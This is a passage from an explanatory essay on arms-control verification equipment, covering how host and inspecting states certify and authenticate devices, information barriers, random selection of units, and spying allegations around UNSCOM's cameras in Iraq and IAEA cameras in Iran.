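The United States lost its right to X-ray missiles at Votkinsk when the INF inspections ended in May 2001. Under START I, the team that stayed on watched missiles leave through the same gate without seeing inside their motors.

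## Who supplies the device and how each side comes to trust it

CargoScan was an American machine on Soviet territory, so the Soviet side worried about what else it might record. If Soviet engineers had built it, the Americans would have had to wonder whether it was built to show a permitted missile whatever the canister held. Any device that measures something secret raises both concerns, and easing one can worsen the other. A host that keeps the device in its own locked laboratory can be fairly sure that nobody has added a transmitter, but the inspecting side cannot tell what the host has done to it.

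### Certification and authentication

Certification is the host's check that a device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what was agreed. Brotz notes in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that it has to satisfy several offices, because safety, physical security and information security are usually separate responsibilities. For example, a detector with a high-voltage supply may be unacceptable near explosives even if it cannot transmit anything.

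According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, authentication by the inspecting side should confirm that the equipment matches its design, works as designed, and has no hidden feature that would let through material that differs from what the host declared.

Inspectors cannot authenticate a device just by testing how it behaves. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of the "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work properly in tests but give false results in use. Suppose a host builds a detector that lights a green lamp for plutonium, and hides a small radio receiver inside. When the inspectors test the detector, it correctly shows green for plutonium and red for lead. During the inspection, a signal from the next room turns the lamp green for an empty box. To find the receiver, the inspectors would have to open the detector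 and know what should be inside.

Certification has a similar difficulty, because a device can reveal a secret without displaying it. Suppose a detector lights a green lamp once it has counted 10,000 gamma rays. If one container takes 50 seconds and another takes 100, anyone with a watch can work out that gamma rays from the first are being counted at twice the rate. Tolk lists short counting times among the leaks that a host should look for, along with radio signals, sound and high-frequency signals on cables. The host can prevent this leak by making every measurement last the same amount of time.

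Brotz reduces both processes to testing whether the equipment has all the agreed functions and no others. The two sides first write down every function they will allow. They then compare the circuit diagram with the written requirements, the circuit board layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. Software is easy to check once both sides trust a reference copy, because they can compare the software with that copy bit by bit. It is much harder to establish that the reference copy does only what the requirements allow. Brotz expects some doubt to remain, and notes that many of the tools for these comparisons do not exist yet.

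The host and the inspecting side want similar designs. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, found that both would ask for simple, modular equipment with full documentation and no "black boxes", meaning parts that only one side understands. The host also wants equipment that stores nothing sensitive when it is off and reveals nothing when it breaks. The inspecting side cares more about tamper-indicating features, because the host controls the building where the device will stand.

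Secret keys are one source of conflict between these wishes. When inspectors are absent, their sensor can add a cryptographic code to each reading to prove where the reading came from and that nobody has changed it. The sensor needs a key that the host does not know, but MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the requirements of both sides. Even when the data stay readable, as under START I, a cautious host could suspect that the code carries a hidden message.

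### Why the last private access matters

Brotz treats whichever side last had sole control of a device as its supplier. If a host buys a commercial camera and keeps it in a cupboard until the inspectors arrive, the camera counts as host-supplied. Who owns or made the device matters less than who had the chance to alter it unobserved.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone. If the inspectors check it on Monday and the host takes it away on Tuesday, the inspectors can no longer rely on their check. The host has the same problem if the order is reversed. A final joint examination only partly solves this, because each side may want to keep its methods secret, and some of the best methods destroy the device.

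### Equipment from the inspecting side

An inspecting side that supplies the device knows the design and can complete its own checks at home. The host then has to certify a rival's machine, often in limited time and without detailed drawings.

Under the INF Treaty, the host's escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country, with the inspectors present, to check that it could not perform functions unconnected with the inspection. They had to finish before the team left for the site. On some visits the team could name its destination four hours after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there, so the examination might have to fit into half a day. If an item failed, the host could impound it until the inspectors left the country.

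Equipment at the point of entry was kept in tamper-proof containers inside a secure store, which had a "dual key" system so that neither side could open it without the other. As long as the store was secure, nobody could get to the equipment alone between visits, so an earlier examination remained reliable.

On short visits under the treaty, the inspectors also supplied the camera, but only the host's escorts could take pictures with it, at the inspectors' request. The camera had to produce instant prints in duplicate, one for each side. This let the host control where the camera pointed, and the inspectors did not have to rely on the host's film or equipment.

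The United States needed similar checks on the equipment foreign inspectors used at its sites, and by 1997 it had set up a Technical Equipment Inspection Program. Staff checked that the equipment complied with the relevant protocol, was safe to operate and posed no serious threat to national security. The On-Site Inspection Agency ran the programme with other federal agencies. Because the agency also sent American inspectors abroad, the examiners could consult colleagues who used such equipment themselves. The programme covered START I, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and chemical weapons agreements. By 1999 the Department of Energy had begun to apply the same process to equipment for IAEA inspections.

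The IAEA normally designs, builds and authenticates its own instruments, but it sometimes shares equipment with the state or the company that runs the plant. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, explain that modern automated plants need expensive instruments deep inside the process, where installing two sets would cost more and expose more technicians to radiation. Under the model safeguards agreement, the agency must also avoid unnecessary duplication. But with shared equipment, an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs may find it easier to deceive the agency, and outsiders may doubt that the agency's conclusions are independent.

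The agency accepts shared equipment only on strict terms:

- The head of the safeguards department must approve each arrangement, after specialists have looked for ways to defeat the equipment as it will actually be used.
- The equipment stays under the agency's seals or joint seals. The operator may not open it without the agency present, even if it breaks down and holds up the plant.
- The agency approves and installs every software update.
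- The operator does not see the agency's measurement before declaring its own. Suppose a store holds 1,000 kilograms of uranium and the instrument reads slightly low, at 996. An operator who saw that figure first could remove 4 kilograms and declare 996, and the records would match.

Under Brotz's rule, an instrument that the operator paid for can become the agency's if the agency has checked it alone and sealed it. Tolk and Zendel report that operators have found these limits frustrating and ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the agency must treat its partner as a potential adversary who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably obtain a copy to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of the system's housing. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility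 Operator*, likewise say that authentication severely limits other people's access to the equipment.

### Equipment from the host

American laboratories usually assume that the host will supply and handle the device used to measure nuclear warheads. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explains that the host's facilities have safety, health, environmental and security rules unrelated to the treaty, and that the host knows how to meet them. Certification is also much easier for a host that has had the device all along.

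This weakens authentication for the inspecting side. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that a device that has recorded classified information may never leave the host country, and that the inspecting side may not analyse the device. The inspectors therefore cannot take it apart afterwards to check for a hidden switch.

Testing the device beforehand is also difficult. A convincing test would use a sample whose contents the inspectors know and the host does not. But MacArthur and colleagues point out that the samples are several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inside the host's building. It is hard to see how inspectors could put one into the machine without the host knowing which it was. MacArthur's group suggests using an electronic generator that imitates the detectors' signals, which would test everything except the detectors.

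Inspectors can still add something of their own to a host's device. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) describes a 2009 exercise in Norway in which British inspectors verified the dismantlement of a mock bomb. The host supplied the seals and its staff applied them, but the inspectors first coated each seal with adhesive containing glitter, in a room where the rules were looser. The flakes set in a random pattern, which the inspectors photographed and later compared using their own software. The host could easily have made another seal, but not one with the same pattern. Some of the seals, however, began to peel off the painted walls.

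### Equipment from the open market

Buying the device from a shop seems to avoid the problem, since neither side made it. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the purchaser stays anonymous so that an adversary cannot tell which units to alter. The purchases should include compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into machine instructions, because an altered compiler could insert a function that is not in the source. Tolk would also buy enough processors and memory chips for the life of the treaty, preferably from one production lot, to simplify inspection.

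Ordinary commercial products are cheaper than custom equipment, but they tend to break the rule against additional functions. A security camera, for example, may include a microphone and a wireless connection, which are unwelcome in a weapons plant. Buying anonymously does not help if the manufacturer has put the same hidden feature in every unit. Whichever side takes delivery then has sole control of the device and, in Brotz's terms, becomes its supplier. The open market is therefore more useful as a source of parts than as a fourth kind of supplier that both sides can trust.

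### Joint design and information barriers

In joint development, the two sides design the device together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. This way, neither has to work out from a finished product what the other's machine does. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes a variant in which one side provides a module of particular interest to it, in a form the other can still trust.

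Governments have tried joint design mainly on information barriers. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) describes a layout in which the detectors and the computer that interprets their readings are inside the barrier, and only an unclassified result passes to a display outside. The result usually concerns an "attribute", such as whether the mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, and a green light means that it is.

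The host must also prevent inspectors from changing the threshold. Suppose inspectors know that a component contains between 0 and 8 kilograms of plutonium. They could set the threshold at 4 kilograms, then at 2 or 6 depending on the result, halving the range each time. After ten tests they would know the mass to within about 8 grams, even though the machine showed only a red or green light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), its purpose was to examine the technical, legal and financial issues involved in having the IAEA verify nuclear material released from the two countries' defence programmes. The IAEA needed evidence that a closed container held plutonium from weapons, but could not be allowed to learn details that might help someone build a weapon.

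The partners designed a system called AVNG to check three attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below a threshold, and whether the mass was above a threshold. The ratio matters because weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*. One detector measured gamma-ray energies, which differ between the two isotopes, and another counted neutrons to help establish the mass.

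The initiative ended in 2002 without either country placing weapons plutonium under its arrangements, but the technical work continued. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) reports that the United States paid for the final system, which the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated in Russia in 2009. The system relied more on software to control information than earlier American systems had, and its detection equipment was housed in what was essentially a shielded room instead of shielded boxes.

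Luke regards AVNG as proof that adversaries can design such a system together. In the early stages, the experts met twice a year and held monthly conference calls, though the project took so long that many of the people working on it changed. Their task was also unusually well defined, because both governments had already agreed on the three attributes to measure and that all three needed protection.

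Authentication remained incomplete. The Americans insisted on joint measurements of plutonium standards, but these would not have revealed a hidden switch, and Luke calls them less than ideal. In an earlier demonstration for Russian visitors, the Americans had made their own system somewhat more convincing. The Russians chose which sample the machine would measure again and saw the machine shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*.

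Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative in 2007, the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had attempted such research together. Because Britain must not pass on weapons secrets and Norway must not acquire them, they designed their information barrier without discussing any. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a light, battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts, which showed whether the ratio of plutonium isotopes passed a threshold. The engineers wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code closer to the machine's own instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate.

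The 2009 exercise in Norway used two prototypes, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The inspectors used the system four times, and it confirmed the simulated plutonium each time. In 2012 the partners tried the device at Dounreay in Scotland on real plutonium samples of hundreds of grams. They then improved its accuracy and tested the new method on internationally recognised standards in 2014. They could now show that the device worked in a laboratory on samples of known composition.

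They still called it a research tool. It was unclear how to interpret a result from an unknown object in a working weapons plant. In the 2009 exercise the two sides had only pretended to authenticate and certify their equipment. The exercise also exposed what the participants called the "initialisation problem". A green light shows only that an object has the agreed attributes, so a lump of weapon-grade plutonium that had never been in a bomb could also pass. The inspectors asked for documents on the object's history, but the host supplied those too.

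The inspectors reported high confidence in 2009, when the host was cooperative. In a 2010 exercise at a British site, the organisers told the host to put security first, and the Norwegian inspectors left with little confidence. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust in the other side's intentions. They warn that people who work together closely can mistake trust for confidence. The same mistake is a risk when the two sides design a device together.

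### Random selection

Even when both sides design a device together, one of them has the last private access to it before use and could tamper with it. MacArthur and colleagues propose making several copies, all of which the host certifies. The inspecting side then randomly picks one to use and at least one more to take home and dismantle, and the two sides store the rest under joint seal. They test the chosen unit together before using it. The host has the last private access to every copy, but cannot know in advance which one the inspectors will use.

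Suppose the host supplies ten units and has altered one. The inspectors draw one unit for use and examine the other nine perfectly.

Chance that the altered unit goes into use undetected = 1/10 = 10 per cent

Chance that the inspectors find it = 9/10 = 90 per cent

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every unit is equally likely to be drawn, and the host cannot influence the choice. If the host could steer inspectors to the altered unit half the time, the chance of escape would be 50 per cent.
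- The examination finds any alteration, including one inside a chip.
- Nobody alters or swaps a unit after the draw, either at the site or on the way to the inspectors' laboratory.
- The host has altered exactly one unit. If it had altered two, at least one would be among the nine, and the inspectors would be certain to find it.
- The inspectors can afford to examine all nine and do not need any as spares.

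The last assumption is expensive. If the inspectors examine fewer units, a host that knows the number can sometimes do better by altering more than one:

| Units examined | Number of altered units that suits the host best | Altered unit in use, none found | Inspectors find an alteration |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

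Examining more than five units makes an attempt to cheat much more likely to be exposed, but does not reduce its chance of success. The host would have to supply more than ten units to bring that chance below 10 per cent.

Once the other nine units have passed, the chance that the unit in use is altered depends on how suspicious the inspectors were beforehand, so the 10 per cent figure does not measure it. Suppose they thought there was a one-in-five chance that the host had altered a unit. In 100 such cases, 80 hosts would be honest and all their units would pass. Of the 20 hosts that cheated, two would have the altered unit in use. The nine examined units would therefore be clean in 82 cases, and in two of those, or about 2.4 per cent, the unit in use would be altered.

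MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, caution that random selection does not solve every problem. Inspectors can examine a unit in their own laboratory, where they have time and can destroy it, but they must maintain continuity of knowledge over both the unit in use and the units they take away. Building the system from modules helps because modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship, though very small parts are easier to lose track of.

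Inspectors can also be distracted or influenced. Hauck and colleagues consulted a psychologist and looked at how stage magicians work. People often miss a change in an object when their attention is elsewhere, so a host could swap a unit during a fire alarm or while someone brings in a birthday cake. A host could also influence which unit the inspectors choose by making one easier to reach and hurrying them. The obvious defence against a swap is to put each unit in a tamper-indicating container as soon as the inspectors have chosen it.

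The 2010 UK–Norway exercise tested random selection on seals, which are much simpler than detectors. The Norwegian inspectors chose two sets from the host's supply. They took one set away for destructive analysis, and the host carried the other into the facility in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view. NORSAR reports that both sides lost sight of the seals at some points before the host's staff applied them. The random selection worked, but the third assumption behind the 90 per cent figure was unverified while the seals were out of sight.

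### How much confidence each side needs

MacArthur and colleagues state that the host requires "total" confidence in certification, while the inspecting side requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. The word "appropriate" comes from a definition that a US government task force adopted in the early 2000s.

The difference exists because a host cannot take back a warhead design once it has leaked, whereas an inspecting side that receives one false reading may still discover the cheating through satellites, documents or a later visit. Norway and the United Kingdom similarly expect a verification system to combine many elements, each of which may be weak by itself.

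No host can have total confidence in a complex device. If Brotz is right that comparisons of function leave some doubt, the host shares that doubt. American designers give information barriers several layers because any one of them might fail. Luke would use a barrier only where a risk analysis shows that sensitive information could leak and that the loss would harm the host. That decision requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Other specialists hold that both sides need equal confidence. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* says that both parties need "full trust and confidence" in an information barrier, and Benz and Tolk write of giving the host "the same level of assurance" as the inspecting side.

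MacArthur and colleagues argue that the asymmetry is only apparent, for two reasons. Most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position can expect the same treatment when it inspects the other side. Either side can also veto the design. The first reason does not apply to IAEA safeguards, or to Votkinsk after the Russians left Magna. The veto is strongest before the treaty takes effect. Later, an inspecting side that rejects a doubtful device may end up with no measurement at all, which would benefit a cheating host. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, although authentication matters most when the host is not.

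Under its rules for shared instruments, the IAEA insists on controlling the equipment, and the operator must accept a sealed box that it may not open alone. The agency could not defend its conclusions if the operator had been able to change the data, while the operator wants to protect commercial information and keep its plant running smoothly. When a device will measure a nuclear warhead, however, hosts demand near certainty and are usually in a position to insist on it.

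## The fear that monitoring equipment will be used for spying

Hosts insist on checking foreign instruments partly because they fear espionage. Iraq complained of spying throughout the 1990s while it hid weapons from inspectors, and Iran made similar complaints in 2021 and 2025. Inspectors have reason to doubt such complaints because a host can use them as an excuse, but Iraq's were at least partly true.

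The objection has four premises:

1. The device is foreign, because another state's engineers designed, built or installed it.
2. The host cannot examine it fully.
3. It stands near secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
4. The people who run it, or who receive its data, may serve another state.

The host fears that the device may pass its secrets to a rival. The device may have a hidden function that collects something the host never agreed to reveal, or it may collect only what the host allowed and somebody may then leak the data. Engineers may find a hidden function by taking the device apart, but this won't show them whether someone in an office abroad is leaking the data.

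### How the cameras came to Iraq

UNSCOM, the commission that the Security Council created to disarm Iraq, started its camera system at two stands where Iraq tested rocket engines. Iraq was still allowed to make missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres, so inspectors needed to check that the tests were not for a longer-range missile. In April 1993 UNSCOM asked for hardware through the US State Department. According to *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, delivered two video systems within two weeks. The schedule was too tight to consider a wide range of suppliers in other countries.

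In 1993 Iraq refused to let UN inspectors install cameras at its missile test sites. It accepted the cameras in principle but wanted "technical discussions" first, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, and a three-person team under a Russian inspector, Nikita Smidovich, left in July with its work undone. The Security Council threatened "serious consequences". On 19 July Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, accepted a compromise that let the inspectors install the cameras but not yet switch them on (Los Angeles Times, *U.N., Iraq Reach 'Interim Accord' on Missile Test Sites*, 1993). In September Iraq agreed to let the inspectors activate them.

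The system then grew quickly. Livermore's second design, in service from June 1994, extended it to 25 facilities, and Usborne (1995), in *TV link keeps watchful eye on Saddam's bomb factories*, reported about 125 cameras by August 1995. For the first three years, recorders at the sites stored pictures and logs of electricity use on magnetic tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect.

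In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the images to Baghdad by radio. Technicians built relay stations along the routes to carry the signals over long distances. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) confirms that a newly completed relay system was giving inspectors live pictures from critical sites. Inspectors no longer had to wait for the next tape to see whether someone had moved a machine.

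UNSCOM depended on governments for much of what it used. The same report calls UNSCOM's finances precarious, warns that its savings would run out by the middle of the year, and thanks about 50 governments for staff, equipment and other help. Tucker, who had served on an UNSCOM team, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that many inspectors came on loan from national defence laboratories. Tucker adds that they were told not to take orders from any government, but that national interests still influenced the thinking of many, perhaps unconsciously.

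### What The Washington Post reported

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post published Barton Gellman's investigation into the radio link, which drew on documents and anonymous US government employees. According to these sources, the technicians who installed and maintained the link were American intelligence operatives, and the relay stations they built contained hidden equipment for intercepting Iraqi military communications (Gellman 1999). The cameras still did the monitoring that Iraq had agreed to. The intercepted messages had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

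The system's main designer and his team made repeated "maintenance" visits between September 1995 and June 1996. They told UNSCOM so little about their work that its director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed with the designer several times. Washington later recalled the colonel. US officials chose not to tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, although the CIA reportedly told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The officials had considered that discovery could discredit international inspections, but judged that it was unlikely and that the intelligence was worth the risk.

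Ekeus did not believe the story. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents dismantled them all the time and would have noticed anything out of place. This is a serious objection, but the agents may not have known what a relay station should contain, or may have opened the wrong ones. If 3 of 20 stations had held hidden equipment and the Iraqis had dismantled five at random, they would have missed all three about 40 per cent of the time. They would have had a better chance of finding the equipment if they had concentrated on the stations nearest their own bases.

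*The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, Iraq's list of grievances, protests that legal immunities prevented Iraq from opening the inspectors' packing cases, and it objects to visits to bicycle makers and ice plants. It does not mention the relay stations. This omission does not settle whether they contained spying equipment, because Iraq may have failed to find it.

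### The separate operation against Iraqi security forces

UNSCOM knowingly took part in a different eavesdropping operation, which targeted the Iraqi security units that moved and hid banned weapons. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reports that inspectors first carried radio scanners around Iraq, and that the United States replaced these with automated equipment in March 1998. The security units also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find weapons could also help a government that wanted to overthrow him.

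| | Interception through the camera relays | Monitoring of Iraqi security forces |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ordinary military communications | Units that hid weapons and guarded the president |
| Link to UNSCOM's task | Little or none | Direct, with side benefits for Washington |
| UNSCOM's chairmen | Denied any knowledge of it | Knew of it and wanted it |
| US government in 1999 | Would neither confirm nor deny it | Confirmed it |

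The Clinton administration confirmed the operation against the security forces in January 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials said they had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request, given Butler and Duelfer the relevant intercepts, and kept the rest. They blamed Iraq for using the same people to protect its weapons and its leader. Officials admitted to TIME that the intercepts could provide details on possible bombing targets.

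US officials were much more guarded about the relays. In January a senior official had told reporters that the United States did not put people on UN teams to act as its agents. Spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial when Gellman interviewed them for the March report. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. The claim that equipment was hidden in the relays therefore rests on a detailed press report, not an official admission. The officials' silence makes the claim more credible, though governments often refuse to discuss intelligence whether or not a story is true.

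### How far the evidence supports each premise

The first premise is true of nearly all equipment that an inspecting side supplies, but it proves little by itself. In Iraq, it mattered more that technicians from one interested government had designed, built and maintained the link.

The second premise is partly true. Immunity prevented Iraqis from opening the packing cases, but they could and did open the relay stations. They had no agreed description to compare the parts with, so they could not examine the stations fully.

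Negotiators usually worry about what a camera can see inside the plant. In Iraq, the relay stations were away from the monitored plants, and the secrets at risk were messages transmitted nearby. A rule that protected only the factory floor would not have covered those messages.

The Iraqi evidence most strongly supports the fourth premise, and it applies to both sides. Tucker recounts that Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995 and then recognised Ekeus's interpreter as an Iraqi agent he had placed in UNSCOM. If Gellman's sources were right, each government had people secretly working for it inside the commission.

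Even when all four premises are true, they show only that a device could be spying. To show that a particular device has spied, the host needs further evidence, such as a part with no agreed purpose or a stolen picture in a rival's possession.

A host state can also use a justified fear of spying to help conceal violations. In October 1997 Iraq demanded that all Americans working for UNSCOM leave the country, and the Security Council condemned the demand as unacceptable. If the Post's account is correct, Iraq had good reason to suspect some of them. But Iraq had also spent years submitting false declarations, and losing the Americans would have weakened the search for what it was hiding.

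### The end of UNSCOM and the reforms of UNMOVIC

UNSCOM's camera monitoring had already ended when the newspaper reports appeared. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler, already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for the commission to be abolished.

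In March 1999 a UN panel recommended keeping intrusive monitoring but changing who carried it out. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, and monitoring to serve only the Security Council's resolutions. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. A chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, links this decision to allegations that UNSCOM was biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy.

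The organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published for UNMOVIC changed several arrangements:

- Governments had paid most of UNSCOM's staff. UNMOVIC was to employ most of its own, on UN terms that forbade them to take instructions from any government. It could accept experts paid by a government only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.
- Governments could still supply intelligence, but only to the chairman and one small office, and no intelligence was to flow back. Staff could tell a government what kind of information would help them, so it might still learn something about their plans.
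- UNMOVIC's own technical division became responsible for installing and maintaining all equipment, the work that the American technicians had done on the relays.

UNSCOM had relied largely on contributions from governments, but UNMOVIC was funded by a small share of the revenue from Iraq's oil exports, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). UNMOVIC therefore had less need to accept technicians and hardware offered free of charge.

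These reforms addressed the fourth premise better than the second. A UN contract changes who pays a technician and who can dismiss them, but it can't show whether the technician also secretly works for someone else. The plan gave no office the specific task of searching new equipment for hidden functions.

The reforms did not persuade Iraq either. It rejected the resolution that created UNMOVIC because the text did not guarantee an end to sanctions. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when Iraq faced the threat of invasion. Removing a host's stated fear of spies may therefore achieve little if the host has another reason to refuse.

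Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan worried that the spying allegations would damage future arms control. A State Department spokesman replied that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But states in voluntary arrangements can refuse inspectors more easily than Iraq could if they fear similar spying.

### Iran's claims about Karaj and the 2025 strikes

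On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel, took down the IAEA's four cameras and for months refused to let the agency replace them. Iran said in a letter of 28 October that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to carry out the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

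Iran offered no evidence for the idea, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, categorically rejected in a report in November and called "simply absurd" in an interview quoted by TRT World. On 17 December Grossi showed reporters the same kind of camera. DT Next's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021) summarises his argument that the camera was a commercial model, that inspectors kept it under seal, and that the seals would register any attempt to open it. He also said the cameras could not transmit once installed.

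This is a good answer to the claim that somebody hacked the cameras from a distance. It would not apply everywhere, since the IAEA receives remote data from many plants in other countries. A seal also reveals tampering only when somebody checks it, so it cannot stop a saboteur from copying a memory card.

A leak from IAEA headquarters would not explain much either. Iran had denied the agency access to new recordings since February 2021, so any leaked pictures would have been at least four months old. They might still have shown the layout of the workshop, but an employee's photograph might have shown it too.

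When inspectors examined the damaged cameras in September, the storage unit of one was missing, and its loss remains unexplained. Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) reports Iran's claim that the attack destroyed the unit, but Grossi doubted this. If someone took it, it could have been a saboteur who wanted the pictures or an Iranian official who wanted to keep them from the agency, so the missing unit supports neither accusation.

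Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute by agreeing that Iran could examine a camera. Under an agreement reproduced by the IAEA (2021), Iranian security and judicial officials would receive a sample camera with technical information and analyse it in the presence of inspectors. IRNA (2021), the Iranian state news agency, quoted a spokesman as saying that Iran could not open the cameras without the IAEA's consent. Iran was right about this, and the IAEA responded by offering access as well as denying that the cameras were used for spying.

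One clean sample camera does not prove that the installed cameras are identical to it. Iran could have gained more assurance by picking the sample at random from the batch the agency was about to install.

Iran made a broader accusation after Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Days after the ceasefire, the deputy speaker of parliament, Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would bar Grossi from visiting and remove surveillance cameras. According to the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, the reason was that Iran believed Israel had used the monitoring to obtain sensitive data about the sites. The newspaper's report cites no document, image or intercepted message to support the accusation.

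Grossi's response about Karaj does not fully answer the new charge. A camera with no transmitter cannot send pictures to Israel, but somebody could leak the declarations, measurements and inspectors' reports that the IAEA also receives. The accuracy of the strikes is poor evidence of such a leak, however, because Israel clearly had other sources in Iran. It also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists in the same campaign, and cameras in enrichment plants would have been of little use in finding where those people lived. Israel may still have had a source at the IAEA as well.

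The accusation may reflect a real suspicion, since an attacked state has good reason to ask how its enemy chose the targets. But Iran already saw the cameras as something to bargain with, and had threatened to remove them during nuclear talks before the attack.

### How well the replies work

Inspecting bodies often respond to the fear of spying by saying that their staff are international. UNSCOM could have said the same, because its inspectors were legally international civil servants while on a mission. Mixed teams offer more protection than legal status does. If a Russian and an American technician install each relay station together, each has a reason to report anything the other adds. A Russian, Smidovich, led the team that tried to install the first cameras, but American technicians controlled the later radio link and kept their work largely to themselves.

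Open designs would have given Iraq the description of the equipment that it lacked. With an agreed drawing of a relay station, Iraqi technicians could have asked about any part not shown. The drawings would have to cover power supplies, masts and relays as well as cameras, since any of them can contain a hidden function. A function hidden inside a chip would still be hard to find.

Limits on transmission remove some of the opportunity for spying. UNSCOM's original tape system needed no relay stations, and the switch to radio gave foreign technicians a reason to build them around the country and keep visiting them. But tape delays detection. If inspectors collected the tapes every two weeks, a crew that moved banned equipment the day after a collection would have 13 days before anyone saw the pictures.

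As a compromise, the host could carry the signal over its own lines while the inspectors attach an authentication code to each image. No foreign technician would need to build a relay, and if the host cut the line, the inspectors would notice at once.

The host can also ask to read whatever the equipment sends, to check that a camera transmits only the agreed view. It has to search separately for any hidden signal, because reading the declared one will not reveal it. Gellman reports that some of UNSCOM's own technical staff detected transmissions in Iraq whose source they could not identify. Seeing the pictures also helps a host that wants to cheat, because they show which parts of the room the camera misses.

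A host state can inspect the camera and review every image before it leaves the country, but it cannot see who copies those images at the inspectors' headquarters abroad. If the host mainly fears a leak, its best protection is to keep the recordings in the country.

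## Who holds the recordings, and what happens when the host withdraws consent

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from many of the agency's cameras, but it let the cameras run. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal, where inspectors could not view them, and Iran said it would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions.

### Continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that accounts for an item while inspectors are away. It depends on inspectors having a starting measurement they trust, some proof that nobody has altered the record, and the ability to read it.

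Suppose inspectors count 100 containers in a store, seal the door and leave a camera running. Three months later they find the seal intact, and the pictures show nobody entering. They can accept the old count without opening any containers. They could still accept the count if the camera had failed for two days while the seal held, but if both had failed during those two days, they would have to measure the containers again.

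When the host keeps a camera's recordings, inspectors cannot tell at the time whether it is complying. They may be able to confirm compliance later, but only if the host releases the recordings. The camera can still deter cheating by a host that wants the agreement restored, because that host will eventually have to hand the recordings over. This deterrent is lost once the host has given up on the agreement or has already cheated on camera.

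### Three ways to hold the data

When a device sends its data out immediately, the host cannot take back what has already left. A lost signal may mean that the host has cut the connection, or only that a line has broken.

When a device stores its data on site, inspectors collect the data on their visits. In Iran, they removed the cameras' memory with an Iranian representative present, according to IranWire. Inspectors who rely on stored data learn of an event only after their next visit, as UNSCOM did with its tapes in Iraq. If they visit every three months, that can be up to 90 days after the event. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, so sites that store this material need more frequent visits.

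When the host keeps the data, there is no limit to the delay.

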